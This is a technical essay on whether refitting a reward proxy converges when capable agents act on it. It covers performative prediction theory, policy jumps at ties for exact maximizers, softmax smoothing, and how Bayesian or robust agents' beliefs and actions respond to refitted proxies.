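# Reward uncertainty and robust optimization as sources of smooth behavior in capable agents

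## Refitting a proxy and why exact maximizers can prevent convergence

A proxy is a measured or learned objective that stands in for something harder to measure. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay uses a credit score. A company that wants its language model to give helpful answers uses a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Once people or programs act on a proxy, their behavior changes the data behind it, so its owner has to re-estimate it from time to time. This is refitting, often called retraining in the literature.

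Reward uncertainty and robust optimization are two ways to design an agent that acts on a proxy. An agent with reward uncertainty uses the proxy as evidence to form a probability distribution over the unknown reward. A robust optimizer chooses the action with the best worst-case result across a set of candidate rewards. Either design could affect whether refitting converges. The standard convergence guarantee requires behavior to change only a little when the proxy changes a little, and an agent that maximizes its proxy exactly can violate this.

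### The refitting loop

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed the standard theory of refitting and tested it on a simulated bank. The bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability of default. The applicants are 18,357 people from a public credit data set, with ten features each. They can manipulate three of these features: how much of their credit lines they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold.

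In each round of the simulation, the bank deploys its weights, and every applicant sees them and shifts the three features to seem less risky, as far as the penalty for shifting allows. The applicants' default records stay the same. The bank then fits new weights to the shifted features and deploys them, and the applicants respond again. The weights settled within a few rounds when the penalty was large, but did not settle when it was small. In a small-penalty version with only two features, which the researchers could plot, the weights swung back and forth.

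Write θ for the proxy, here the vector of weights. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of proxy θ on a data point z, refitting replaces the current proxy θₜ by

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a proxy θ that stays the same when refitted on the data it produces, so G(θ) = θ. As a simplification, the distribution map has no memory, meaning that a given proxy produces the same data whenever the bank deploys it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys later models in which people adapt over several rounds.

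A stable point need not be the best proxy to deploy. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, where θ is the proxy. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, so the prediction affects the outcome. Refitting under squared loss turns θ into μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, it moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and on towards the stable point of 0.25. But a proxy of 1/3 would have a slightly lower average loss on the data it produces, 0.183 against 0.188. Convergence therefore means that the proxy fits the data it produces, but doesn't guarantee that its consequences are good.

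### When the loop converges

Whether the loop reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data react and on the shape of the loss. Sensitivity, ε, measures the reaction of the data:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all proxies θ and θ′.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability in order to turn one distribution into the other. Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ:

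ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

When γ is large, the loss has a sharp minimum, so a small change to the loss cannot move it far. Joint smoothness, β, is the largest rate at which the gradient ∇ℓ changes as either the proxy or the data point changes.

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues is that refitting converges to a unique stable point, from any start, if ε < γ/β. The proof is short, especially in the version that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give in their survey of the field. Take two proxies θ and φ, and suppose for simplicity that the minima lie inside the allowed range. At G(φ) the average gradient over D(φ) is zero, because G(φ) is the minimum for those data. Now exchange the data for D(θ). They lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so the average gradient at G(φ) is now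 at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But the minimum for the new data is G(θ), and strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from a minimum. Hence G(φ) cannot be far from G(θ):

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting brings any two proxies closer together. Refitting is then a contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to a single fixed point, the one proxy that refitting leaves unchanged. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that proxy by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance more than a thousandfold.

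No general guarantee with a higher threshold is possible. Under squared loss β equals γ, so the threshold is 1. If the outcome is 1 + εθ, refitting replaces θ with 1 + εθ, so at ε = 1 the proxy increases by 1 every round and never converges. Strong convexity is also necessary. Perdomo and colleagues take the linear loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and outcome y = εθ. A linear function has its minimum at an end of the interval, so refitting alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is.

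In a particular case, though, the loop may converge even when ε is well above the guaranteed threshold. In the simulated bank, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the threshold was 0.027 or lower, and only the smallest reaction tested, ε = 0.01, met it. A variant that takes a single gradient step per round has its own threshold. None of the tested values met it, but the variant still converged for the small values. Kehrenberg and colleagues restate the theorem as the field's basic result, alongside extensions to losses that are not convex and to distribution maps that depend only on a model's outputs. They also know of no data set recorded by deploying one model after another in the real world. Researchers' knowledge of these loops comes mostly from proofs and simulated reactions.

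### A loop that alternates for ever

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the loss is well behaved and the distribution map alone prevents convergence. The proxy θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is (y − θ)². The outcome y is 0 if θ is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

If the first proxy is θ = 0.8, the outcome is 0, and the best fit to an outcome that is always 0 is θ = 0. Deploying 0 makes the outcome 1, so the next refit returns 1, which makes the outcome 0 again. The refits therefore alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No stable proxy exists, because it would have to equal the outcome it causes, but 0 causes 1 and 1 causes 0. From the first refit on, every proxy has the maximum loss of 1. A bank or company that left the proxy at 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4.

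No finite ε works for this map. The proxies 0.499 and 0.5 differ by 0.001, but the distributions they cause are one unit apart, a ratio of 1,000. Closer pairs on either side of 1/2 give arbitrarily large ratios.

Smoothing out the jump would restore a stable point, but would not by itself restore convergence. The argument that a stable point exists goes back to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and to Herbert Simon, who asked in 1954 whether a published forecast could come true despite people's reactions to it. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's retelling, the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast. The graph of that function runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. But if the outcome is one minus the forecast, the function is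 continuous and has a stable point at 1/2, yet refitting sends 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.2 back to 0.8.

The theorem requires a condition stronger than continuity. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The square root is continuous at zero but not Lipschitz there, because its slope grows without limit. Finite sensitivity means that the distribution map is Lipschitz. If the loss is also convex and continuous, and the set of proxies is closed and bounded, then a stable point exists. Convergence also requires the multiple to be small.

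### Why an exact maximizer jumps

The alternating example contains no agent, but it is easy to add an exact maximizer to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation service that sends drivers to whichever road it predicts will be fastest, which then fills up. Let θ be the service's estimate of how good a side road is, and let the main road have a known value of 1/2. If θ is 1/2 or more, every driver takes the side road, and its measured quality falls to 0. If θ is less, nobody takes it and its measured quality is 1. The jump in the data comes from the drivers' choice, which switches completely when the reward gap g = θ − 1/2 changes sign.

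The maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, covers the general case in which a continuous objective depends on a parameter and the options form a fixed, closed and bounded set. The best attainable value then changes continuously with the parameter, but the set of best options may not. That set is only guaranteed to be upper hemicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of parameters approaches a limit, and a sequence of options that are best for those parameters approaches some option, then that option is among the best at the limit. A sufficiently small change in the parameter therefore cannot make a clearly inferior option best, although even the slightest change can break a tie and remove options from the set.

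*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies this to reinforcement learning, with language models as the main case. The agent acts over many steps and discounts each further step by a factor δ below 1. If the reward changes by at most r in any situation, the value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards changes by at most r now, plus δ times the largest change in later value. That largest change is therefore at most r/(1 − δ). Optimal value is thus Lipschitz in the reward with constant 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

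The policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions, has no such protection. Xu shows that it changes continuously with the reward as long as the best action is unique for all nearby rewards. With finitely many actions, this means that the policy does not change at all until the reward reaches a tie. At a tie, Xu raises the value of one of the tied actions by a tiny amount and works backwards to a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + δ) times that amount, but it makes the raised action the only best one, so an agent that had been choosing another tied action must switch. Breaking ties at random does not prevent these jumps. An agent that spreads its choice evenly over m tied actions shifts (m − 1)/m of its probability, at least half, when one of them becomes the only best action.

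Xu argues that exact ties are not rare in language generation, since many continuations of a text can be equally good. Even rare ties would matter for refitting. Sensitivity is a worst case over all pairs of proxies, so a single tie at which the data change abruptly makes ε infinite. Where success at an action lowers its measured reward, as on the crowded road, refitting also keeps moving the proxy back across the tie.

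However, exact maximization does not always cause a jump. The problem arises when the choice is all or nothing. The loan applicants in the simulated bank were also exact maximizers, but their benefit was linear in their features and their cost was quadratic, so each had a single best response that changed in proportion to the weights.

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt study such a case, in which a classifier either accepts or rejects. A fully informed person then moves exactly to the acceptance boundary or stays put. They prove that the resulting data must show a break unless nobody moves, and that no stable classifier exists once any positive share of the population does not act strategically. Real data often look smoother. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 on the FICO credit score for prime loans, but the distribution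 of scores in a 2003 data set has no visible break there. New York's high school exit exams did show breaks at the cutoff scores, because the teachers who graded them lifted students just over the line. The breaks disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The sharp response appeared where people knew the rule and controlled the result. A highly capable agent might well respond more like those teachers than like the average borrower.

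### Softer choice and its limit

The usual way to remove the jump is to make the agent choose at random, with better actions more likely. Under a softmax rule the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/τ), where the temperature τ sets the amount of randomness. The inverse, 1/τ, measures optimization strength, and τ = 0 is exact maximization. For two actions with reward gap g, the probability of the better-rated one is

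p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)).

The slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p)/τ. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, a value it reaches only at the tie, the choice slope L, the largest change in probability per unit change in the gap, is 1/(4τ). If the gap grows from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5025 at τ = 1, to 0.73 at τ = 0.01, and to more than 0.9999 at τ = 0.001.

Xu proves a bound of the same kind for any number of actions and steps, and for fixed mixtures of several rewards as well as for one. If the reward changes by at most r, the probabilities in any situation change by at most

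r/(2τ(1 − δ)),

in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. The two results agree. In a single choice between two actions, raising one reward by r and lowering the other by r moves the gap by 2r, and 2r times 1/(4τ) is r/(2τ).

The consequence for refitting follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the data depend on the proxy only through the probability of choosing action A over action B. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between the data that A produces and the data that B produces, and let the reward gap change by k for each unit of change in θ. If a tie lies within the range of possible proxies, then

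ε = k · L · d = kd/(4τ).

The guarantee ε < γ/β therefore holds only if τ exceeds kdβ/(4γ). As τ falls towards zero, sensitivity grows without limit, so for any given loss, the theorem no longer applies once optimization is strong enough.

Jagadeesan and colleagues similarly soften behavior with a noisy response model, in which each person reacts perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, θ plus a random error. The aggregate response then changes smoothly with θ, and stable points exist again even when some people do not react strategically. As the error shrinks, people's behavior approaches that of the fully informed maximizers the model was meant to replace. In both models, behavior is smooth because agents are imperfect, so more capable agents would behave less smoothly.

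### The claim about uncertain optimizers

Uncertainty about the reward might provide smoothness from a different source. An agent could compute its best action without error and still have only a vague idea of what the true reward is. A refitted proxy would then be one more piece of evidence, and a slight revision of it might call for only a slight revision of behavior. For a robust optimizer, the set of rewards it guards against would play the part of the belief. If this is right, an agent could be highly capable and the refitting loop could converge all the same. The claim rests on three premises:

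1. Beliefs move smoothly with evidence. A small change in the refitted proxy changes the agent's belief about the reward, or its set of candidate rewards, by at most a fixed multiple.
2. Actions move smoothly with beliefs. A small change in the belief changes the probabilities of the agent's actions by at most a fixed multiple.
3. The product is small enough. The two multiples, times the distance d by which a change of action moves the data, come to less than γ/β.

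If the first two premises required only continuity, the third would have no number to test. Because the multiples combine as a product, a belief that responds gradually to evidence does not guarantee convergence if the agent's choice jumps when the belief crosses a point where options are tied.

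## From a refitted proxy to a belief about the reward

The first premise concerns the agent's belief about the reward. How much a refitted proxy changes that belief depends on whether the proxy is what the agent wants or only evidence of what it wants.

### Proxy as payoff and proxy as evidence

The credit score determines a loan applicant's payoff because the bank uses it to decide who gets the loan. The applicant need not care whether the score measures creditworthiness well. When the bank refits the score, the new version replaces the old one, so an applicant who knows the new weights has no reason to average them with the old ones.

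*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy as evidence instead. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training environment contains no lava, so she leaves it out, and a robot that takes her function literally will drive through lava. A robot using inverse reward design treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, and accounts for the fact that she wrote it with only the training environment in mind.

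Let w be the unknown true reward, written as weights on features such as terrain types, and let f(θ) be the average feature counts of the behavior that proxy θ would produce in the training environment. The model assumes that Alice picks θ with probability proportional to exp(c w·f(θ)), so she tends to pick proxies that lead to truly good behavior. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | θ) ∝ P(w) exp(c w·f(θ)) / Z(w),

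where Z(w) is the sum or integral of exp(c w·f(θ)) over all the proxies Alice could have picked. The constant c expresses how good the robot thinks Alice is at writing rewards. In an approximate version, the robot proceeds as if it had watched c demonstrations of the behavior.

The proxy affects this belief only through f(θ). If Alice changes the weight on lava, the belief stays the same, because the training environment has no lava. For the belief to change smoothly with the proxy, f(θ) must also change smoothly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the imagined robot in the training environment picks its path by a softmax rule. If the robot were an exact maximizer instead, f(θ) would jump at ties between paths, and so would the belief.

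An agent that does not know the true reward does not necessarily treat the proxy as evidence about it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward is a random variable unknown to the agent, but the agent optimizes only the proxy. Refitting the proxy would affect that agent the same way it affects the loan applicant.

### How far the belief moves

Suppose that the agent's belief about the reward gap g between two actions is a normal distribution with mean m and width s. A refitted proxy puts the gap at y, and the agent takes y to be the true gap plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. The posterior is again normal, with

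new mean = m + K(y − m), where K = s²/(s² + σ²),

and width sσ/√(s² + σ²). The mean therefore moves by the fraction K of the surprise, y − m.

If s = σ, K is 1/2. A proxy that puts the gap 0.2 higher than expected then raises the mean by 0.1, and the width falls to 0.71 of what it was. If the belief instead rests almost entirely on 100 earlier proxies, each with an independent error of size σ, its width is σ/10 and K is 1/101, so the same 0.2 difference raises the mean by only 0.002. If σ = 0, K is 1 and the new proxy replaces everything before it, as in the payoff case.

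Changing y shifts the whole posterior without changing its shape, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between the posteriors for y and y′ is exactly K|y − y′|. The first premise is therefore true in this case, and the multiple, K, is below 1 whenever σ is positive.

The figure of 1/101 holds only if the errors are independent. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes this assumption about proxies that a designer writes separately for different environments, and combines them into one posterior. The assumption is less plausible for successive refits, which may share data, raters or a flaw in the measurement. If 100 refits all contain the same error, the agent learns no more from them than from one, but if it counts them as independent, it will still narrow its belief to σ/10, possibly around a wrong value.

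The reward also has to stay fixed. If the true gap drifts between refits by a random step of standard deviation q, old evidence loses value and K settles above zero, at about 0.10 if q is a tenth of σ and 0.62 if q equals σ. In either case, an agent that averages has a memory, which the basic convergence theorem does not allow for.

### Applicants who know the score only in part

Real applicants often don't know exactly how they are scored. FICO, for example, keeps its exact formula secret. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) study agents who hold a prior over which classifier is in use. Their payoff still depends on the classifier itself, but they know the classifier only through evidence, so their situation lies between the applicant's and the robot's. The lender may release a truthful hint, for instance that it ignores collateral. Formally,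 a hint is a set of classifiers that includes the real one. Agents drop every classifier outside the set, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and choose the features that maximize their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing them.

In one of their examples, a lender makes better decisions by revealing only part of the truth. Two thirds of applicants are qualified, and the classifier accepts only applicants with their features. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 3/4. If the lender reveals the classifier, unqualified applicants gain 1/4 by imitating, so the lender accepts everybody and is right two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that the lender gives only a hint, which leaves applicants thinking the classifier is equally likely to accept only qualified applicants' features or only unqualified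 applicants' features. Imitating then costs 3/4 and leaves the chance of acceptance at 1/2, so nobody imitates and every decision is correct.

How smoothly such a belief changes depends on the prior. Suppose that applicants consider every acceptance threshold between a and b equally likely, and a new hint raises a by 0.01. The belief moves by only 0.005 in Wasserstein-1 distance. But the hint eliminates a tenth of the probability if the interval was 0.1 wide, and half if it was 0.02 wide. If there are only two possible classifiers and they are equally likely, the probability of one jumps from 1/2 to 1 when the other is ruled out.

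Cohen and colleagues keep the deployed classifier fixed. If the lender refitted it, applicants would also need a belief about how much the new classifier might differ from the old one.

### Continuity and slope in general

Continuity is easy to obtain outside the normal case. *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (Latz, 2019) proves that the posterior changes continuously with the data if the data are finitely many numbers with normal errors. This holds for any prior and practically any model of how the unknown quantity produces the data, even one with jumps. Continuity in Wasserstein-1 distance also requires the prior to have a finite mean distance from zero.

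Continuity is weaker than the first premise. In one of Latz's examples, the prior and the error both have standard deviation 1, but the agent sees the cube of the usual observation, so the posterior mean is half the cube root of the data. If the data move from 0 to 0.001, the mean moves from 0 to 0.05, which is 50 times as far, and this ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks. Latz considers this tolerable in most practical applications, but it would be unacceptable in a refitting loop. Taking the cube root of the data first removes the problem.

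If the data are rounded, the posterior may not even be continuous. When Latz rounds the data down to a whole number before the update, the posterior jumps as the data pass from 0.999 to 1. Categorical data can have the same effect, so the agent's belief could jump if the agent sees the proxy only as a star rating or a pass mark.

Earlier work, including *The Bayesian Approach To Inverse Problems* (2013), had proved the Lipschitz property under stronger assumptions, using another measure of distance between beliefs. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, extends it to Wasserstein-1 distance for data within any bounded range, and gives explicit constants. They depend on Z, now the average likelihood of the observed data under the prior, scaled so that the best-fitting reward has likelihood 1. In total variation distance, Sprungk's bound is

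distance between posteriors ≤ (1/Z) × average change in the log-likelihood,

where the average is over the prior. Precise evidence makes Z small, because few rewards fit it well. In the normal case with s = 1 and data that match the prior mean, 1/Z is 1.4 at σ = 1, 10 at σ = 0.1 and 100 at σ = 0.01.

These are upper bounds, and the mean in the normal case never moves further than the proxy does. But other features of the belief become more sensitive as σ falls. If the prior mean is 0 and y rises from 0 to 0.1, the probability that the first action is better rises from 0.50 to 0.53 at σ = 1, but to 0.84 at σ = 0.1.

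Sprungk also shows why changes to the prior matter more as evidence becomes precise. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1 and the evidence points ever more exactly to 0.5. Moving all the prior probability within 0.01 of that point to 0.51 changes the prior by at most 0.0004 in Wasserstein-1 distance, but the posterior then concentrates at the edge of the cleared interval, 0.01 away from where it was. The posterior therefore shifts at least 25 times as far as the prior, and clearing a narrower interval makes this ratio larger. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds showing that sensitivity to changes in the prior or the likelihood will in general grow as Z falls towards zero.

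Sprungk's bound is consistent with the figure of 1/101, where a more concentrated belief moved less, because that figure describes a change in one observation while the other 100 stay the same, and the bound covers changes to the likelihood as a whole. If the owner of the proxy discovers a measurement error and corrects all 100 earlier values by 0.2, the mean moves by the full 0.2, which is twice the width of the belief when σ = 1. Having many observations therefore protects the belief against one odd refit, but not against a correction to all of them.

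### Small errors in the model

So far the agent has used the same model of how rewards give rise to proxies. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) ask what happens if such a model is slightly wrong. With finitely many possible outcomes, the conclusions change little. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91, and small errors about the number of coins or their fairness hardly change that probability.

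With continuous data, the answer can change completely. In an example from Owhadi and colleagues, an agent wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation near 0.5. Model A is a family of distributions with a parameter t between 0 and 1. Most of the probability lies near 0 when t is small and near 1 when t is large. Model B is the same, except that for every t below 0.999 it divides the density in a tiny gap around 0.5 by a billion. The narrower the gap, the closer the models are in total variation distance. Yet the posterior mean is 1/2 under model A and close to 1 under model B, because in model B only the distributions with t of at least 0.999 could easily have produced the observation.

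Their theorem generalizes this to almost any standard model and any size of perturbation, however small. If the agent measures the data finely enough, some perturbed models lead to posterior values at or beyond either end of the range the prior allowed. More data do not prevent this, and neither does knowing any finite amount more about the distribution. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that the posterior mean can still be anywhere from 0 to 1 after fixing the prior distribution of any finite number of moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on).

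Sprungk replies that the result depends on how one measures closeness. Models A and B are close when averaged over all possible data, but for the actual observation their log-likelihoods differ by about 20.7, the natural logarithm of a billion, at nearly every value of t. Sprungk's measure holds the observed data fixed, so the models are far apart under it and the Lipschitz bound does not require their posteriors to be similar.

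One could also object that model B is contrived, since somebody placed its gap exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst cases in this kind of analysis always depend on the data, and that excluding models that make the data improbable also limits learning. Their example is a quantity whose prior estimate can be at most 1/2. If every model must give the data the same probability, the posterior estimate still cannot exceed 1/2, but nothing can be learned. If the probability may differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the limit rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99. They accept that such limits are not the only measure of robustness, and suggest asking instead how often typical data would lead two priors to different conclusions.

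The objection is weaker for the refitting loop than it first seems, because the first premise is about changing the evidence under a fixed model, whereas brittleness is about changing the model. The two overlap in a case like model B, where moving the observation just out of the gap would drop the estimate from near 1 back to about 1/2. An agent with such a model would violate the premise in practice, while one that assumes broad, smooth errors would not. Two agents with almost the same model could still draw opposite conclusions from the same proxy, even as each responds smoothly to further refits.

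Statisticians have also changed the updating rule. *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2023) can guarantee stability for ordinary updating only across a very strict class of models, but proves it for a much more practical class when the β-divergence replaces the log-likelihood as the loss. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) conditions on data close to those observed instead of on the exact data, which is approximately the same as raising the likelihood to a power below 1. In the normal case, a power of 1/4 is the same as multiplying σ² by 4, so the agent needs four times as many observations to reach the same certainty. With s = σ, K falls from 1/2 to 1/5.

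## Why maximizing expected reward still produces jumps

The second premise, that actions change smoothly with beliefs, fails for the standard Bayesian agent, which picks the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. Its choice can flip from one action to another even when its belief shifts gradually, because the posterior affects the choice only through its mean.

### The posterior matters only through its mean

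Take an agent that acts over many steps, and fix one of its possible policies. Let n(x) be the expected number of times that this policy leads to situation x, with each later step discounted by the factor δ. The value of the policy under a reward R is then

V(R) = Σ n(x) R(x).

The counts n(x) depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore gives

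E[V(R)] = Σ n(x) E[R(x)],

which is the value of the same policy under the averaged reward. Since this is true of every policy, the best policy for an uncertain reward is the best policy for its mean. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for finitely many situations and actions. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the proof to infinitely many, provided that total rewards are bounded.

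Schwarzer and colleagues use this result in practice. They train a network under squared error to predict rewards from examples of people's behavior. The best prediction under squared error is the posterior mean, so the network doesn't need to represent uncertainty. An agent with the full posterior would behave the same way. The width of its belief about a reward gap could be 0.01 or 10 without changing its behavior, as long as the mean stayed the same. The agent may even know that the averaged reward is false, since the average of two very different candidates is usually neither of them.

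In the lava example, Alice's proxy gives no information about the true weight on lava. If the robot's prior for that weight is symmetric around zero, the mean stays at zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward treats lava as neutral and drives through it whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. Their robot instead plans for the worst case among several reward functions sampled from the posterior.

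The argument assumes that the agent cares only about expected reward and learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If the agent also penalizes variance, the width of its belief about the reward affects its choice again.

For the normal belief of the previous section, the agent picks the first action when the posterior mean m + K(y − m) is positive, which happens when

y > −mσ²/s².

If the prior mean m is 0.1 and s = σ, the agent switches at y = −0.1. If the belief is based on 100 earlier proxies, so that s = σ/10, it switches only at y = −10. A firmer belief moves the jump further away, and if proxies always lie between −1 and 1, no single refit can cause it. But ten refits in a row at −1 bring the mean to zero, and an eleventh makes the agent switch completely.

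### Mixtures of rewards

Xu reaches a similar conclusion for language models that train on several kinds of task, such as mathematics and coding, with a separate reward model for each. In this analysis the language model acts on a weighted sum,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N,

where the weights may depend on the situation but always add up to 1. If none of the component rewards changes by more than r, the mixture doesn't either, so mixing never amplifies a disturbance. It doesn't remove ties, however. Xu breaks a tie under the mixed reward with a tiny change, as in the single-reward case, and adds this same change to every component. Because the weights add up to 1, the mixture changes by exactly that amount and the policy jumps. The proof works for any number of components, however much they disagree.

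A posterior over finitely many candidate rewards looks like such a mixture, with the probabilities as weights. But applying Xu's result to it is an inference, because Xu holds the weights fixed and changes the rewards. When a proxy is refitted, the evidence changes the probabilities while the candidate rewards stay the same. Xu notes that weights that depend on the rewards would need a fuller analysis. For posteriors, a small example shows that changing only the weights can also produce a jump.

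### Two hypotheses and a safe action

Suppose that an agent considers two hypotheses about the reward, H₁ with probability q and H₂ with probability 1 − q. Action A pays 1 if H₁ is true and 0 otherwise. Action B pays 1 if H₂ is true and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are q for A and 1 − q for B, so the agent can expect to get

max(q, 1 − q).

The maximum expected reward changes continuously with q, falling from 1 to 1/2 as q rises from 0 to 1/2, and then rising back to 1. The agent takes action B until q reaches 1/2, where it switches to A. At q = 0.499 and q = 0.501, it expects the same reward, 0.501, but takes opposite actions. The agent is almost as uncertain as it can be at these values, so high uncertainty does not prevent a jump.

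Adding a cautious option does not remove the jump. Suppose a safe action pays 0.6 under either hypothesis. The agent now takes B when q is below 0.4, the safe action when q is between 0.4 and 0.6, and A when q is above 0.6, so its behavior jumps twice instead of once. If B, the safe action and A produce data at 0, 1/2 and 1, each jump is half as large as before, but an arbitrarily small change in q can still cause one, so sensitivity remains infinite.

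Letting the agent randomize does not by itself remove the jump. If it takes A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is linear in p. Unless q is exactly 1/2, the best p is 0 or 1.

### Gathering information first

A capable agent that is unsure about the reward could try to learn more before acting. Suppose asking a question reduces its reward by 0.1, and the answer names the true hypothesis with probability 0.8. Asking and then following the answer has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 under either hypothesis. The question works like a safe action worth 0.7, so the agent asks when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. If H₁ is true, the agent takes A with probability 0 when q is below 0.3, 0.8 in the middle range, and 1 above 0.7, so its behavior still has two jumps, now of different sizes.

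The same happens with longer plans. A plan specifies what to do after every possible series of answers. If its expected reward is u₁ under H₁ and u₂ under H₂, its value to an agent with belief q is qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂, which is a straight line in q. With finitely many plans, the best attainable value is the maximum of these lines, so it is piecewise linear and convex. The agent changes its plan where a different line becomes the highest.

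Smallwood and Sondik proved the general version in 1973, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. They study a controller that must infer the hidden state of a system, such as a machine in need of maintenance, from imperfect signals. An unknown reward fits this model if we treat the true reward as part of the hidden state. With finitely many steps left, the best attainable payoff is a piecewise linear, convex function of the probabilities the controller assigns to the possible states. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) explains that if there are finitely many possible signals, the space of these probabilities therefore divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the best action is constant within each region.

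If the task has no last step, the value is still convex but may no longer be piecewise linear, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes, although piecewise linear functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Even so, the agent's behavior can jump. If an agent with finitely many actions would start with A under one belief and B under another, its first action must switch abruptly somewhere on any gradual path between the two beliefs, because a finite set of actions has no gradual path from A to B.

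Planning ahead can make the jumps smaller. Two neighboring plans may differ only in what the agent does after an unlikely series of answers, and then switching between them hardly affects the data. Fine-grained answers with noise that differs from case to case can also spread out the final choice. Information gathering alone doesn't guarantee either effect, and the jumps remain large in the single-question example.

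### When the choice is continuous

The choice of action does not jump near the current belief if the same action stays the unique best one throughout a neighborhood of that belief, which is the condition Xu gives for rewards. With finitely many actions, the size of that neighborhood depends on the best action's lead over the runner-up. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) includes a result of this kind for decisions over several steps. The choice stays the same if the lead is more than twice the largest change in any action's value. A change of r in the mean reward can change values by r/(1 − δ), so a lead above 2r/(1 − δ) is enough, or above 0.2 when r is 0.01 and δ is 0.9. The condition fails when a refitting loop moves the belief through a tie, so the choice can still jump there.

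The other condition applies to actions that the agent can adjust by degrees, such as a price or a share of a budget. If the possible actions form a closed, bounded and convex set, and expected reward is continuous and strictly concave in the action, then a best action always exists. It is unique because strict concavity rules out flat stretches and second peaks, and it changes continuously with the belief as long as expected reward does.

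A convex set of actions is not enough by itself. Suppose that the agent divides a budget between A and B, giving the share a to A, and receives a under H₁ and 1 − a under H₂. Its expected reward is a straight line in a with slope 2q − 1, so it puts everything on one side and switches at q = 1/2, as before. Now suppose that an uneven split also costs (μ/2)(a − 1/2)². The best share becomes

a = 1/2 + (2q − 1)/μ,

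or the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. At μ = 2 the share simply equals q. At μ = 10, a rise in q from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the share only from 0.5 to 0.52. At μ = 0.1, the share has already reached 1 when q is 0.525. The slope is 2/μ, so stronger curvature means a weaker response.

*The Price of Relearning* proves the general bound. Let μ be the least curvature of the expected reward, and suppose that a change in the belief alters its gradient by at most h at every action. If both best actions lie inside the allowed range, the argument that proved convergence of refitting applies again, with μ in place of the curvature γ of the refitting loss, and gives

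distance between the old and new best actions ≤ h/μ.

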